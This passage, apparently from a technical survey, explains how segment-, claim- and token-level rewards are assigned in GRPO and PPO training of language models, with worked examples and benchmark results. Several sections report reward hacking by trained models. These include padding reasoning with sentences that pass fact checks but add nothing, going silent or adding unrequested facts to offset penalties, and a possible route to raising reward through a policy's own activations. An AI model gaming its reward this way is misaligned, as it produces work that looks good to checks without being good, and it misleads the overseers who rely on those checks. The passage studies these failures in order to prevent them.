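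A replication would be fairly easy to attempt, because Yin and colleagues released their code and trained models. According to OpenTrain AI, a website that tracks research code, they last updated the code on January 8, 2025, and nobody was maintaining another verified version in August 2026. They also trained a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with segment rewards, but the *meta-llama-3.1-segment-ppo Model Card* has no benchmark scores. The matching whole-response reward model, *meta-llama-3.1-instruct-8b-bandit-rm-700k*, had 17 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

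No developer seems to have reported using the method in a large chat model. Companies publish little about their reward models, so some may use similar methods privately. In April 2026, Nikulkov, who works at Meta, still described a single score at the final token as the standard approach and mentioned sentence rewards only as a possibility.

Research on finer rewards has continued mainly in reasoning tasks. Guo and colleagues assign credit to segments of mathematical solutions, but they estimate that credit by sampling instead of learning a segment reward model. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* adds token rewards to GRPO, taking them from a model that scores reasoning steps. With all other settings the same, the added rewards improved results in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, with average gains between 2.5% and 9.4%. This October 2026 work still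 used models of between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, no larger than the Llama model that Yin and colleagues trained.

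## How are segment rewards used without a value model, as in GRPO?

GRPO replaces a value model's prediction with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. A value model's prediction changes as the response gets longer, but the group average is the same for every token. With only one reward per response as well, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

Without a value model, each segment reward needs something to be compared with. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, also describes a version with a reward after every reasoning step. This version normalizes the step rewards from all responses together, using one mean and one standard deviation, and gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onward. As a result, rewards for opening steps are compared with rewards for conclusions, a problem that location-aware normalizers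 address in PPO. It would be fairer to compare segments that serve the same purpose in different responses.

### Comparing segments with the same number

Some prompts fix the segments in advance. If a prompt asks for captions for three photos, the second caption in every response should describe the same photo. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SD-GRPO*, use this to normalize each segment's reward against the segments with the same number in the rest of the group. If $r_{i,s}$ is the reward for segment $s$ of response $i$, and the group has $G$ responses, then

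$$\hat A_{i,s} = \frac{r_{i,s} - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}, \qquad \mu_s = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_{i,s}, \qquad \sigma_s^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_{i,s} - \mu_s)^2$$

All tokens in the segment get this advantage, and the rest of GRPO stays the same. The method needs no value model and no extra samples.

Suppose a prompt asks two questions about a chart, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Here are four responses, with the average of the two rewards as the whole-response reward:

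| Response | Reward, answer 1 | Reward, answer 2 | Ordinary GRPO, all tokens | SD-GRPO, answer 1 | SD-GRPO, answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +1.41 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −1 | −1 |

Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from responses B and C, because their rewards equal the group average. SD-GRPO reinforces the correct answer in each and discourages the wrong one.

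### How much credit goes to the wrong segment?

Kim and colleagues measure the problem by writing the whole-response advantage as the segment's own advantage plus an error, $\hat A_i = \hat A_{i,s} + \eta_{i,s}$. Normalization gives both advantages a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If $\kappa_s$ is the correlation between them, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta_{i,s}^2] = 1 + 1 - 2\kappa_s = 2(1-\kappa_s)$$

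In the example, the correlation is 0.71 for both answers, so the average squared error is 0.59. The error grows with the number of segments. If a response has $S$ segments with independent, equally variable rewards, the correlation between one segment's reward and the average reward of all segments is $1/\sqrt{S}$, so the error is 0.85 for three segments and 1.24 for seven.

The theorem also covers the effect on the model. The error multiplies the segment's gradient, which is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and the average squared size of that sum grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens. This assumes that the gradients of two tokens in the same segment don't, on average, point in opposite directions. The assumption is safe because, for tokens sampled from the current policy, the average dot product of two such gradients is exactly zero, for the same reason that subtracting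 a baseline doesn't bias the gradient. But the theorem treats the error and the gradient separately, and the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages, so it doesn't strictly prove that the misassigned update grows with length.

When segments are independent, the misassigned credit is mostly noise. The wording of answer 1 doesn't affect whether answer 2 is right, so the effect of answer 2's reward on the tokens of answer 1 averages out over many samples. SD-GRPO should therefore learn more from the same number of samples, but ordinary GRPO should eventually reach the same result.

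### Results on captions and chart questions

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text. In the first task, the model saw three, five or seven unrelated photos side by side and wrote three sentences about each. The reward was BERTScore, which measures how close a text's words are in meaning to those of a reference, here a human-written description. The baseline was ordinary GRPO with the average of the same segment rewards, so the two versions differed only in how the rewards were assigned to parts of the text. Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment had no such comparison.

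SD-GRPO scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than standard GRPO on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The largest gains came with seven photos, which is consistent with the theorem. The 2-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 19.2 before training, 33.2 with standard GRPO and 35.7 with SD-GRPO. The gains were 1.7 to 4.3 points with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. All figures are averages of three training runs. With the 4-billion-parameter model and three or five photos, the gain under standard GRPO was about as large as the variation between runs, but SD-GRPO was ahead in all 12 comparisons.

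In the second task, the model answered four questions about a group of two or three charts, either directly or after one or two sentences of reasoning. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers under standard GRPO:

| Model size | Direct: whole-response | Direct: segment | Reasoning: whole-response | Reasoning: segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 29.5 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 31.6 |
| 4 billion | 33.3 | 34.1 | 35.3 | 37.6 |
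| 8 billion | 39.1 | 37.6 | 39.1 | 41.3 |

SD-GRPO gained 1.0 to 2.3 points with reasoning, but its results without reasoning were mixed. Kim and colleagues attribute this to length, since a direct answer has few tokens that misassigned credit can affect. That fits their theorem, but the test had only 272 questions, so one point is fewer than three questions. Of the three gains with reasoning, only the 4-billion-parameter model's clearly exceeds the variation between runs. The three Dr. GRPO comparisons with reasoning also favored SD-GRPO, by 1.0 to 3.2 points, which makes a real advantage more likely.

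### When captions share context

The third task was to caption scientific figures with two to seven labeled parts. The captions depend on each other. For example, the first might introduce an abbreviation that the rest use, or explain what the colors mean. SD-GRPO gives the tokens of the first caption no credit for improving later ones, whereas PPO with segment rewards does, because a token's return includes later rewards.

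Kim and colleagues therefore tried a blend of the two advantages:

$$\hat A^{\text{blend}}_{i,s} = \alpha \hat A_{i,s} + (1-\alpha)\hat A_i$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, response B in the earlier example would get +0.5 for its first answer and −0.5 for its second. For the figures, the whole-response advantage came from scoring all the captions together as one text. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, on both versions of the training reward:

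| Advantage | All captions scored as one text | Average over single captions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response | 0.416 | 0.392 |
| Segment | 0.412 | 0.404 |
| Blend | 0.420 | 0.404 |
| Average of segment rewards, given to every token | 0.403 | 0.392 |

The blend matched segment advantages on single captions and beat both alternatives on the complete text. It also came out ahead when GPT-4o compared the captions with the human-written ones without seeing the figures. In that comparison, the blend led pure segment advantages by 11 percentage points for this model and 17.5 for the 8-billion-parameter one, and on both models the widest gap was in fluency. Mixes with $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.75 scored almost the same on the complete text, though Kim and colleagues ran each only once.

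The last row of the table shows that segment rewards help little here if GRPO averages them before use. But rewarding each segment in isolation misses qualities that depend on several segments, such as repetition. Two captions can each be fine on their own but repeat the same content. The experiment doesn't show whether the blend helped mainly by measuring such qualities or by giving early captions credit for later ones, because the whole-response advantage does both.

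### When earlier text changes what a good score is

Segments at the same position in different responses also follow different text, which can make their rewards hard to compare. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve a mathematics problem and then state their confidence in the solution. The reward for the second segment is $-(q-c)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not.

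Suppose half the solutions in a group are correct. Confidence statements earn an average reward of −0.04 after correct solutions and −0.36 after wrong ones, so the group mean is −0.20. A response that states a confidence of 0.5 after a wrong solution earns −0.25. GRPO discourages this response because its reward is below the group mean, even though it is more honest than most statements after a wrong solution. Pavlenko and colleagues compare its reward only with those of the other responses whose solutions were wrong, which gives it an advantage of +0.11.

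On a 3-billion-parameter model, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 6.9 to 3.0 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the plain group mean gave a smaller gap (2.0 against 3.2 points), but the model trained with it solved fewer problems (72.7% against 75.1%). The method needs large groups, because if only one solution in a group is correct, its confidence statement is compared only with itself and its advantage is zero. Pavlenko and colleagues used 32 responses per prompt.

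### Estimating a segment's contribution

In these experiments, a program can score each segment directly. The steps of a mathematical solution usually have no such score, because only the final answer can be checked. In Segment Policy Optimization, Guo and colleagues estimate what each segment contributes to getting the final answer right:

1. Find the tokens to which the policy gave a low probability, and end a segment after every five of them.
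2. At each boundary, let the policy finish the solution nine times. The share of correct answers is the estimated value of the text so far.
3. Subtract the value before a segment from the value after it. The difference is the segment's advantage.
4. Apply this advantage only to the low-probability tokens in the segment.

If three of nine continuations from the start of a segment are correct, and six of nine from its end are correct, the segment's advantage is +0.33. Segments don't need to be matched across responses, because each one is compared with its own starting point.

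On GSM8K school mathematics, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% with this method, compared with 45.7% with GRPO. Without the fourth step, the method still reached 55.0%. But ordinary GRPO rose to 53.6% when Guo and colleagues restricted it to low-probability tokens in the same way. With that restriction in both methods, using segment advantages improves accuracy by only about 3 points.

Sampling nine continuations per boundary would take too much compute for long solutions, so a second version builds a tree. The policy generates six different openings of 30 tokens, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways. Guo and colleagues then compare each segment with the five others that continue the same text, which makes the comparisons fair. Every sampled segment can serve as training data. On MATH500, with responses limited to about 4,000 tokens, this version scored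 82.8%, compared with 75.2% for GRPO. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the lead shrank to less than a point, so the model seems to have learned mainly to reach answers sooner.

Estimated rewards are also noisy. If the true chance of success is one half, the share of successes among nine continuations has a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of 0.24. An advantage of +0.33 could therefore easily be due to chance. Guo and colleagues found small samples sufficient in practice, but *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (Teng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that with eight continuations, the advantages of early tokens often had the wrong sign. Training on these advantages gave worse results than ordinary GRPO.

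### Adding penalties for single tokens

Some faults need no comparison at all. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, trained a model to write search advertisements for the Chinese company Baidu. A banned word is a fault wherever it appears, so they simply add a token penalty to the usual GRPO advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \alpha\, r_{i,t}$$

The token reward $r_{i,t}$ is negative for blacklisted words and overused phrases, and 0 for everything else. The response advantage $A_i$ reflects qualities that can only be judged from the complete advertisement, such as its relevance and its predicted conversion rate (roughly, how often it leads to a sale). If an advertisement has an advantage of +1.2 and a banned word in it has a reward of -0.5, the word's total is +0.7, so training still makes it more probable, but by less than the words around it. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents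 via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) uses the same kind of sum for search agents, with a reward for each step.

Wang and colleagues compared the sum with a version that used the same rewards only for whole responses. After 150 training steps, the sum gave a higher diversity score (0.965 vs. 0.923) and a higher predicted conversion rate (0.203% vs. 0.184%). They report no repeated runs. In live use, RELATE raised the conversion rate by 9.19% over an old production system, but a model with only supervised training had already raised it by 5.25%. The live test doesn't show what the token penalties contributed.

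### Where the rewards come from

None of these methods learns from people's judgments of segments. SD-GRPO compares text with reference answers, though people did write the references for the captions. The methods of Pavlenko et al. and Guo et al. check final answers against known solutions. RELATE comes closest to human feedback because its conversion model predicts how customers behave, but that prediction applies to the whole advertisement. RELATE's token penalties come from a word list and a count of repeated phrases.

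SD-GRPO could take its segment rewards from a model trained on human feedback. Normalizing within the group would remove the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward, which is one difficulty with such models. But most human preference data are for chat responses, which rarely have segments that match across the group.

### Responses whose segments do not line up

Suppose a user asks how to keep a houseplant alive. One response opens with watering, another with light, and a third with a question about the species. Comparing their first sentences would mostly reward the choice of topic. If only one response has a ninth sentence, that sentence's reward is its own group mean, so its advantage is zero however bad it is.

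Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by controlling the format. For the photos, their program inserted the numbered labels itself. For the scientific figures, the model had to write the labels, and a response with missing or misplaced labels got a reward of −1. They suggest that a language model could divide up text that has no natural segments. The language model would also have to match the segments by content, and points that only one response makes, including the unrequested additions that a segment reward ought to catch, would still have no counterpart.

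Another approach is to compare whole responses first and divide the result afterwards. Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2026), in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, do this for product searches, where a model rewrites a customer's request as a better query. They run the search with different runs of neighboring phrases and record how much the results improve when a phrase joins them. In one example, adding "coats" to the two phrases before it raised the score from 0.50 to 0.72. The average improvement is the phrase's contribution, and its tokens share it. If $\phi_t$ is the contribution of token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens, then

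$$A_{i,t} = T\,\frac{\phi_t}{\sum_k \phi_k}\,A_i$$

The average advantage over all tokens is still $A_i$. If a response has two phrases of equal length and the first contributes three times as much as the second, an advantage of +1 becomes +1.5 for the first phrase and +0.5 for the second. But an advantage of −1 becomes −1.5 and −0.5, so the most useful phrase in a worse-than-average response gets the largest penalty.

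The method still worked well for search. On a set of Amazon shopping queries, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 0.522 for the ranking of its results, compared with 0.418 for GRPO. In a second task, the model summarized customers' tastes and was scored by a Bradley–Terry reward model. The lead was smaller there, and a judge model favored the new method over GRPO by 49.1% to 42.5%. A search engine can handle a fragment of a query, but Nath and colleagues note that standard preference reward models are not built to score incomplete text. Using this approach for chat would therefore require a reward model that can score fragments sensibly.

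## How are fact checks of single claims turned into rewards?

Wu and colleagues trained their factuality reward model on errors that people had marked. People can't mark every response a policy writes during training, so later methods check the responses automatically. A program extracts the factual claims, compares each with a source such as Wikipedia or the documents supplied with the question, and maps the verdict back to the tokens that contain the claim.

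### RLFH: the policy checks its own statements

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, call their method RLFH. Hallucination is the usual word for a model making things up. The policy writes a response and then acts as its own checker:

1. Split the response into sentences and list the separate factual statements in each.
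2. Retrieve Wikipedia passages and label each statement correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong. "Vague" means that the passages don't settle the matter.
3. Rate how useful each statement is for answering the question, from 1 to 5.
4. Find the statement's words in the original response and put its reward on the last of them.

The truthfulness reward is $f \cdot |g|$, where $f$ depends on the label and $g$ on the usefulness. For Qwen2.5-7B, $f$ is 0.45 for a correct statement, −1.0 for a vague one and −1.7 for a wrong one, and $g$ is 1 for a usefulness of 4. With this reward alone, such a statement would pay off only if its chance of being correct was above 79%, and the policy would learn to say little. Each sentence therefore earns a second reward for its content:

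$$r_{\text{info}} = 1.2\,\ln\Big(1 + \max\big(-0.9,\ \textstyle\sum_i g_i\big)\Big)$$

The sum covers the statements in the sentence. The first statement with a usefulness of 4 adds 0.83, the second 0.49 and the third 0.35. This lowers the break-even chance to 40% for the first statement, 56% for the second and 63% for the third, so each further guess in a sentence must be more likely to be true to raise the expected reward. In Fine-Grained RLHF, a relevant sentence raised the expected reward if its chance of being true was above 20%. However, the penalty for vague statements also reduces the reward for true statements that the retrieved passages don't cover.

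Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions with PPO and kept the judgments but changed where the reward goes. The scores are the average share of statements that a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged correct on three test sets:

| Reward placement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| End of response | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| End of each sentence | 65.5% | 66.9% |
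| End of each statement | 66.8% | 68.6% |

Giving one reward per statement worked better than giving one per response for both models, but some of the gain may come from refusing hard questions. When asked for biographies, the Qwen model answered 73% of requests before training, 65% after training with one reward per response and 59% after training with one per statement. Llama's results on the questions most like its training data are more convincing. After training with statement rewards, it answered all of them, and made more correct statements per answer than before training (6.2 compared with 4.6) and slightly fewer wrong ones.

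The choice of checker also affected the score. Qwen scored 66.8% whether the checker was the current policy or a frozen copy of the original model, but only 64.3% when the checker was DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Wen and colleagues warn that a model that judges itself could approve its own errors. The Wikipedia passages limit this risk, but only if the model reads them correctly.

### FSPO: the check sets the sign

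Checking claims can also help with reasoning. Li and Ng (*The Hallucination Dilemma*, 2025) found that models with large-scale reasoning training, such as DeepSeek-R1, hallucinated more than comparable models without it. They examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to false reasoning steps. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalize a false step if the answer is correct.

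Their method, FSPO, asks a language model whether the evidence supports each reasoning sentence (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). The average of these scores is added to the reward for a correct answer, and GRPO computes the response's advantage $A_i$ as usual. FSPO then changes the sign for some sentences. The published rule lists several cases, but it reduces to

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} +|A_i| & \text{if the evidence supports the sentence} \\ -|A_i| & \text{if the evidence contradicts it} \\ A_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

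If a response has an advantage of +0.8, the tokens of a contradicted sentence in it get −0.8. The check determines the direction of the update, but the size depends on how the whole response compares with the rest of the group. A false sentence in a response with an average reward therefore gets almost no penalty.

Li and Ng argue that FSPO can rescue a policy that has settled on a wrong answer, because the sentence checks still provide a signal. This works if the responses differ in their reasoning. If the responses are identical, every advantage is zero, and changing its sign has no effect.

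### BALTO: penalize the wrong words and balance the total

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates the size of the update from the response's overall reward. The method is for questions that come with reference documents and treats a claim as false if the documents contradict it or don't support it.

In a pilot study, Qwen3-8B answered financial questions in groups of eight responses. False tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average, yet 94.7% of the groups contained at least one response with a false claim. If all eight responses contain an error, a yes-or-no reward for the whole response gives them all the same score, which provides no training signal for GRPO. If only some do, GRPO lowers the probability of everything in the faulty responses, including the roughly 97% of tokens that aren't false.

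BALTO first finds the words responsible for each error. A language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, extracts the claims, checks them against the documents and quotes the shortest wrong passage in each false claim. For example, in "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", only "11.4%" may be wrong. A program matches the quoted text to the response's tokens, ignoring differences in formatting and punctuation if necessary. If the model can't isolate the error, the whole claim counts as false. Otherwise, the rest of the claim is neutral. Text that makes no checkable claim is also neutral.

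If a response has $N^-$ false tokens and $N^+$ supported tokens, the advantages are

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if token } t \text{ is false} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{if it is neutral} \end{cases}$$

With 2 false and 40 supported tokens, each supported token gets an advantage of $2/40 = 0.05$. The total is $2 \times (-1) + 40 \times 0.05 = 0$. Adding 40 more supported tokens would halve the advantage to 0.025, so padding doesn't increase the total. In a response without false tokens, every token gets an advantage of zero, so BALTO learns only from responses that contain an error. If a response has false tokens but no supported ones, only the penalties remain.

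These numbers replace GRPO's group comparison, while the clipping stays. The advantages lie between −1 and 1 only if there are at least as many supported tokens as false ones, though Li and colleagues describe them as always staying in that range. With 10 false and 2 supported tokens, each supported token would get +5. As in SD-GRPO, no token gets credit or blame for what follows it. If the words "revenue declined by" lead the model to state a false number, only the number is penalized.

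### Results on three benchmarks

The benchmarks were ConFiQA, whose documents contradict real facts by design; RAGTruth, which covers several tasks with source documents; and FinLLM-Eval, the financial questions from the pilot. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of responses with no false claims. The second is the percentage with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response to the same prompt.

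| Model | Training | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 68.2 / – | 40.4 / – | 34.6 / – |
| | GRPO, yes-or-no reward | 92.8 / 93.5 | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 |
| | GRPO, share of claims supported | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
| | FSPO | 94.8 / 97.3 | 73.1 / 84.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 |
| | BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 80.3 / – | 62.2 / – | 57.1 / – |
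| | GRPO, yes-or-no reward | 97.8 / 96.3 | 89.8 / 21.3 | 82.0 / 23.3 |
| | GRPO, share of claims supported | 88.0 / 92.8 | 93.1 / 50.9 | 78.2 / 43.6 |
| | FSPO | 95.8 / 98.5 | 87.3 / 57.3 | 77.4 / 42.9 |
| | BALTO | 99.0 / 96.2 | 94.0 / 56.7 | 88.7 / 42.1 |

BALTO has the highest share of responses without a false claim in all six settings. Its lead over the best alternative ranges from less than one percentage point to more than six. Li and colleagues use the product of the two figures as an overall score, and BALTO's is the highest among the trained models. However, GRPO with a whole-response reward achieves most of the same improvement over the untrained model. For Qwen3-8B on the financial questions, GRPO raised the share of responses without a false claim from 34.6% to 91.7%, and BALTO raised it to 92.5%.

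All the trained models lost content on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. The untrained Qwen3-4B has a higher overall score than BALTO on both, but it automatically gets 100% for content because its own answers are the reference. A second set of answers from the same model would sometimes contain fewer claims and score lower.

The same language model supplied the rewards and the test scores, so some of the gains may reflect that model's mistakes. BALTO also did well in two checks that used other evaluators. On ConFiQA, where a program compared the 8B model's answers with the expected ones, BALTO raised accuracy from 70.6% to 80.2%, while the best alternative reached 74.4%. The expected answers follow the documents, so a high score means that the model trusts the documents over what it knows. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, preferred the competing method's answer less than half the time in 11 of 12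 comparisons, although ties did not count as wins.

Li and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose Anthropic model without this training. Its share of clean responses was higher than that of the BALTO-trained Qwen3-8B on the financial questions (96.8%) and lower on ConFiQA (92.9%) and RAGTruth (96.3%).

### What the variance theorem proves

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why BALTO should train more stably. Their theorem compares the variance of its gradient with GRPO's for a response of $T$ tokens. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one token's gradient, then

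$$V_{\text{GRPO}} \ge T\sigma^2, \qquad V_{\text{BALTO}} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big]\,\sigma^2$$

The 4 comes from the advantages. Ignoring their signs, the false tokens add up to $N^-$ and the supported tokens to another $N^-$, and the square of $2N^-$ is $4(N^-)^2$. The theorem assumes that all token gradients have the same variance and that their average correlation isn't negative. BALTO's variance is then certain to be lower if

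$$4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big] < T$$

With exactly 2 false tokens, the left side is 16, so any response of more than 16 tokens meets the condition. But longer responses usually contain more errors. If exactly 2.77% of tokens are false, then $N^- = 0.0277\,T$, and the condition becomes

$$T < \frac{1}{4 \times 0.0277^2} \approx 326$$

A 1,000-token response would have about 28 false tokens, which makes the left side more than 3,000. If the share of false tokens varies between responses but has the same average, the limit is even lower, because squaring gives extra weight to responses with a larger share of false tokens.

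The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so BALTO's variance may well be lower than GRPO's for responses of more than 326 tokens, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The upper bound allows for an extreme case in which the gradients of all false tokens point the same way and those of all supported tokens point the opposite way. If token gradients are uncorrelated, a 1,000-token response with 28 false and 400 supported tokens has a variance of $28 + 28^2/400 \approx 30$ under BALTO and 1,000 under GRPO, in units of $\sigma^2$.

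The theorem also differs from the training runs in other ways. GRPO divides the update by the length of the response, whereas BALTO divides by the smaller number of false and supported tokens. In the uncorrelated example, this reduces BALTO's advantage from a factor of 33 to about 6. If 40% of tokens are supported, the guarantee holds only for responses under about 60 tokens. The theorem also leaves out the variation between responses with different numbers of errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the result as a formal motivation rather than a tight guarantee.

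Low variance isn't necessarily an improvement. Halving all the advantages would cut the variance to a quarter, but it would also shrink the useful part of the gradient. On RAGTruth, the average gradient was much smaller with BALTO (0.020) than with the whole-response methods (0.145 to 0.214). This fits the theorem, but the smaller gradient could reflect less noise, a smaller useful part, or both. The training curves are better evidence of an improvement, since faithfulness rose faster with BALTO on all three benchmarks.

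### Silence, padding and empty steps

If false claims are penalized and true ones get no reward, the safest response is one that makes no claims. If every true claim is rewarded, the policy can offset the penalty for an error by adding facts that nobody asked for. For example, if each supported token has an advantage of +1 and each false token has −1, a response with 40 supported tokens and 2 false ones still totals +38.

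Li and colleagues tested both kinds of imbalance on Qwen3-8B by fixing the advantage of supported tokens. The table uses the same two figures as before:

| Advantage of a supported token | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0 / 64.0 | 78.2 / 36.1 |
| 0.3 | 56.0 / 81.3 | 40.6 / 62.4 |
| 1 | 72.2 / 89.8 | 49.6 / 77.4 |
| $N^-/N^+$ (BALTO) | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |

Responses lost the most content when true claims earned no reward. With fixed rewards they kept more, but false claims were much more common. It is unclear why a fixed reward of 0.3 produced more errors than a reward of 1. Doubling or halving BALTO's positive advantages also lowered the overall score, as did penalizing every word of a false claim.

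Rewarding true sentences can also fill a model's reasoning with useless statements. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models to answer questions from a supplied text. Their method, FaithRL, uses a ready-made checker, HHEM-2.1, to score each reasoning sentence +1 or −1 when the final answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, every reasoning token gets −1. The models learned to write sentences that passed the check but added no information.

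The remedy compares each sentence with all earlier ones to find the most similar. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the new sentence passes the fact check, it counts as redundant, and its reward falls by 0.2 for each restatement of the earlier sentence so far. The first restatement earns 0.8, the second 0.6 and the fifth nothing. A separate penalty for repeated word sequences also reduces the reward.

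FaithRL also cuts the reasoning at the first unsupported sentence and lets the model continue again from there. The two versions have the same beginning, so any difference in their rewards comes from what follows the cut. These are average results on five question-answering sets for a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1:

| Training | Answers supported by the text | Answer accuracy (F1) |
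|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| FaithRL without the redundancy penalty | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| FaithRL without the repetition penalty | 74.1% | 54.7 |
| FaithRL without the second attempt | 67.2% | 54.3 |

The redundancy penalty helped only a little. The second attempt helped far more, and without it the sentence rewards barely increased the share of supported answers. The penalty also misses some padding, because a true but irrelevant new fact doesn't resemble any earlier sentence and still earns the full reward. RLFH's usefulness rating would catch such padding if the judge recognized it.

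### Three kinds of checker

RLFH, FSPO and BALTO all use a language model as the checker. Li and colleagues tested their checker by having people review 90 examples. The checker was right about 81% of the claims it called false, and it found 92% of the false claims. Within the false claims it identified correctly, 95% of its error marks were right. Asking the checker to mark the exact wrong words added an estimated 1% to the time each training step took.

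Language models do much worse when they have to reproduce human error marks from scratch. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between model and human marks on RAGTruth with F1, which combines the share of marked text that is right with the share of errors found. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 42.9 out of 100 and o3 scored 51.8. GPT-5 found 71% of the text that people had marked, but only 31% of what it marked was in the human spans. A 4-billion-parameter model that Dong and colleagues trained for the task reached 63.3. Scores are low partly because of the measure, which can fall from 1.0 to 0.2 for a very short span when a boundary is off by one token. People seldom agree on exact boundaries either.

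*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) checks claims with probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. One probe finds spans that make a factual claim, and another estimates whether each claim is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search supplied their training labels. When a probe flags a claim, the policy has to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate text. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores provide the reward. The tokens of the original claim get no direct penalty.

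On validation data, the second probe ranked a random false claim above a random true one 94% of the time. In use, where it also depended on the first probe's spans, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, but it found only 56% of the false claims. Prasad and colleagues put the cost of computing rewards for 300 training steps at about $3,800, compared with $344,000 for Gemini.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations from Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Correcting flagged claims contributed 13 points, and the other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the response, which led the model to make fewer false claims in the rest of it. Training barely changed the number of claims per response, which was 63.6 before training and 63.4 after, without inserted corrections.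 During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. The researchers caution that this safeguard might fail with more training.

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B as a reward model to detect error spans. During training, it received a higher reward the more its spans overlapped with those marked by humans in RAGTruth. Its F1 rose from 37.3 to 50.4 for locating error spans, and from 74.6 to 78.1 for deciding whether a response contained any error. Training without the span reward gave 44.4 for locating spans and 77.4 for detecting errors, so the span reward improved detection only slightly.

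HARPO then turns the spans into a single reward for the whole response. A response with no detected error gets 1 plus a reward for good writing. Any other response gets minus the fraction of its text that is false. The exact spans therefore have little effect on the reward. Responses with 2% and 10% false text get −0.02 and −0.10, while one with no detected error gets at least 1 unless its writing reward is negative.

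On Qwen3-4B, the share of summaries with a detected error fell from 7.3% to 1.1%, and a creative-writing score rose from 17.0 to 27.5. Training on the error reward alone cut the share to 0.7%, but responses became shorter and the writing score fell to 9.7. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the same reward model to train the policy and to measure its error rate.

### Which checker errors do the most harm?

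Li and colleagues added random mistakes to their checker's labels while training Qwen3-8B on the financial questions. When they removed 20% of the false-token labels, the share of clean responses fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. When they labeled 20% of the supported tokens as false, the share fell to 76.5%, and the responses also lost more content.

The two changes differ greatly in size because supported tokens are much more common. In a response with 2 false and 40 supported tokens, missing 20% of the false tokens removes 0.4 penalties on average. Mislabeling 20% of the supported tokens adds 8 incorrect penalties to the 2 correct ones and raises the advantage of each token still labeled supported from 0.05 to $10/32 \approx 0.31$.

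The real checker is probably much better than this. If one claim in ten were false, the accuracy that people measured would mean that the checker mislabels only about 2% of supported claims. The experiment still suggests that a checker for BALTO should flag a claim only when its confidence is fairly high. A probe that misses 44% of false claims may be less harmful than a judge that finds nearly all of them but also flags many true ones.

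A checker's random mistakes do less harm than its consistent ones because they partly cancel over many responses. If a checker always misses one kind of error, such as a false causal link between two true facts, the reward does not discourage that error, and a test that uses the same checker will not reveal it.

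## How are translation errors and their severity turned into rewards?

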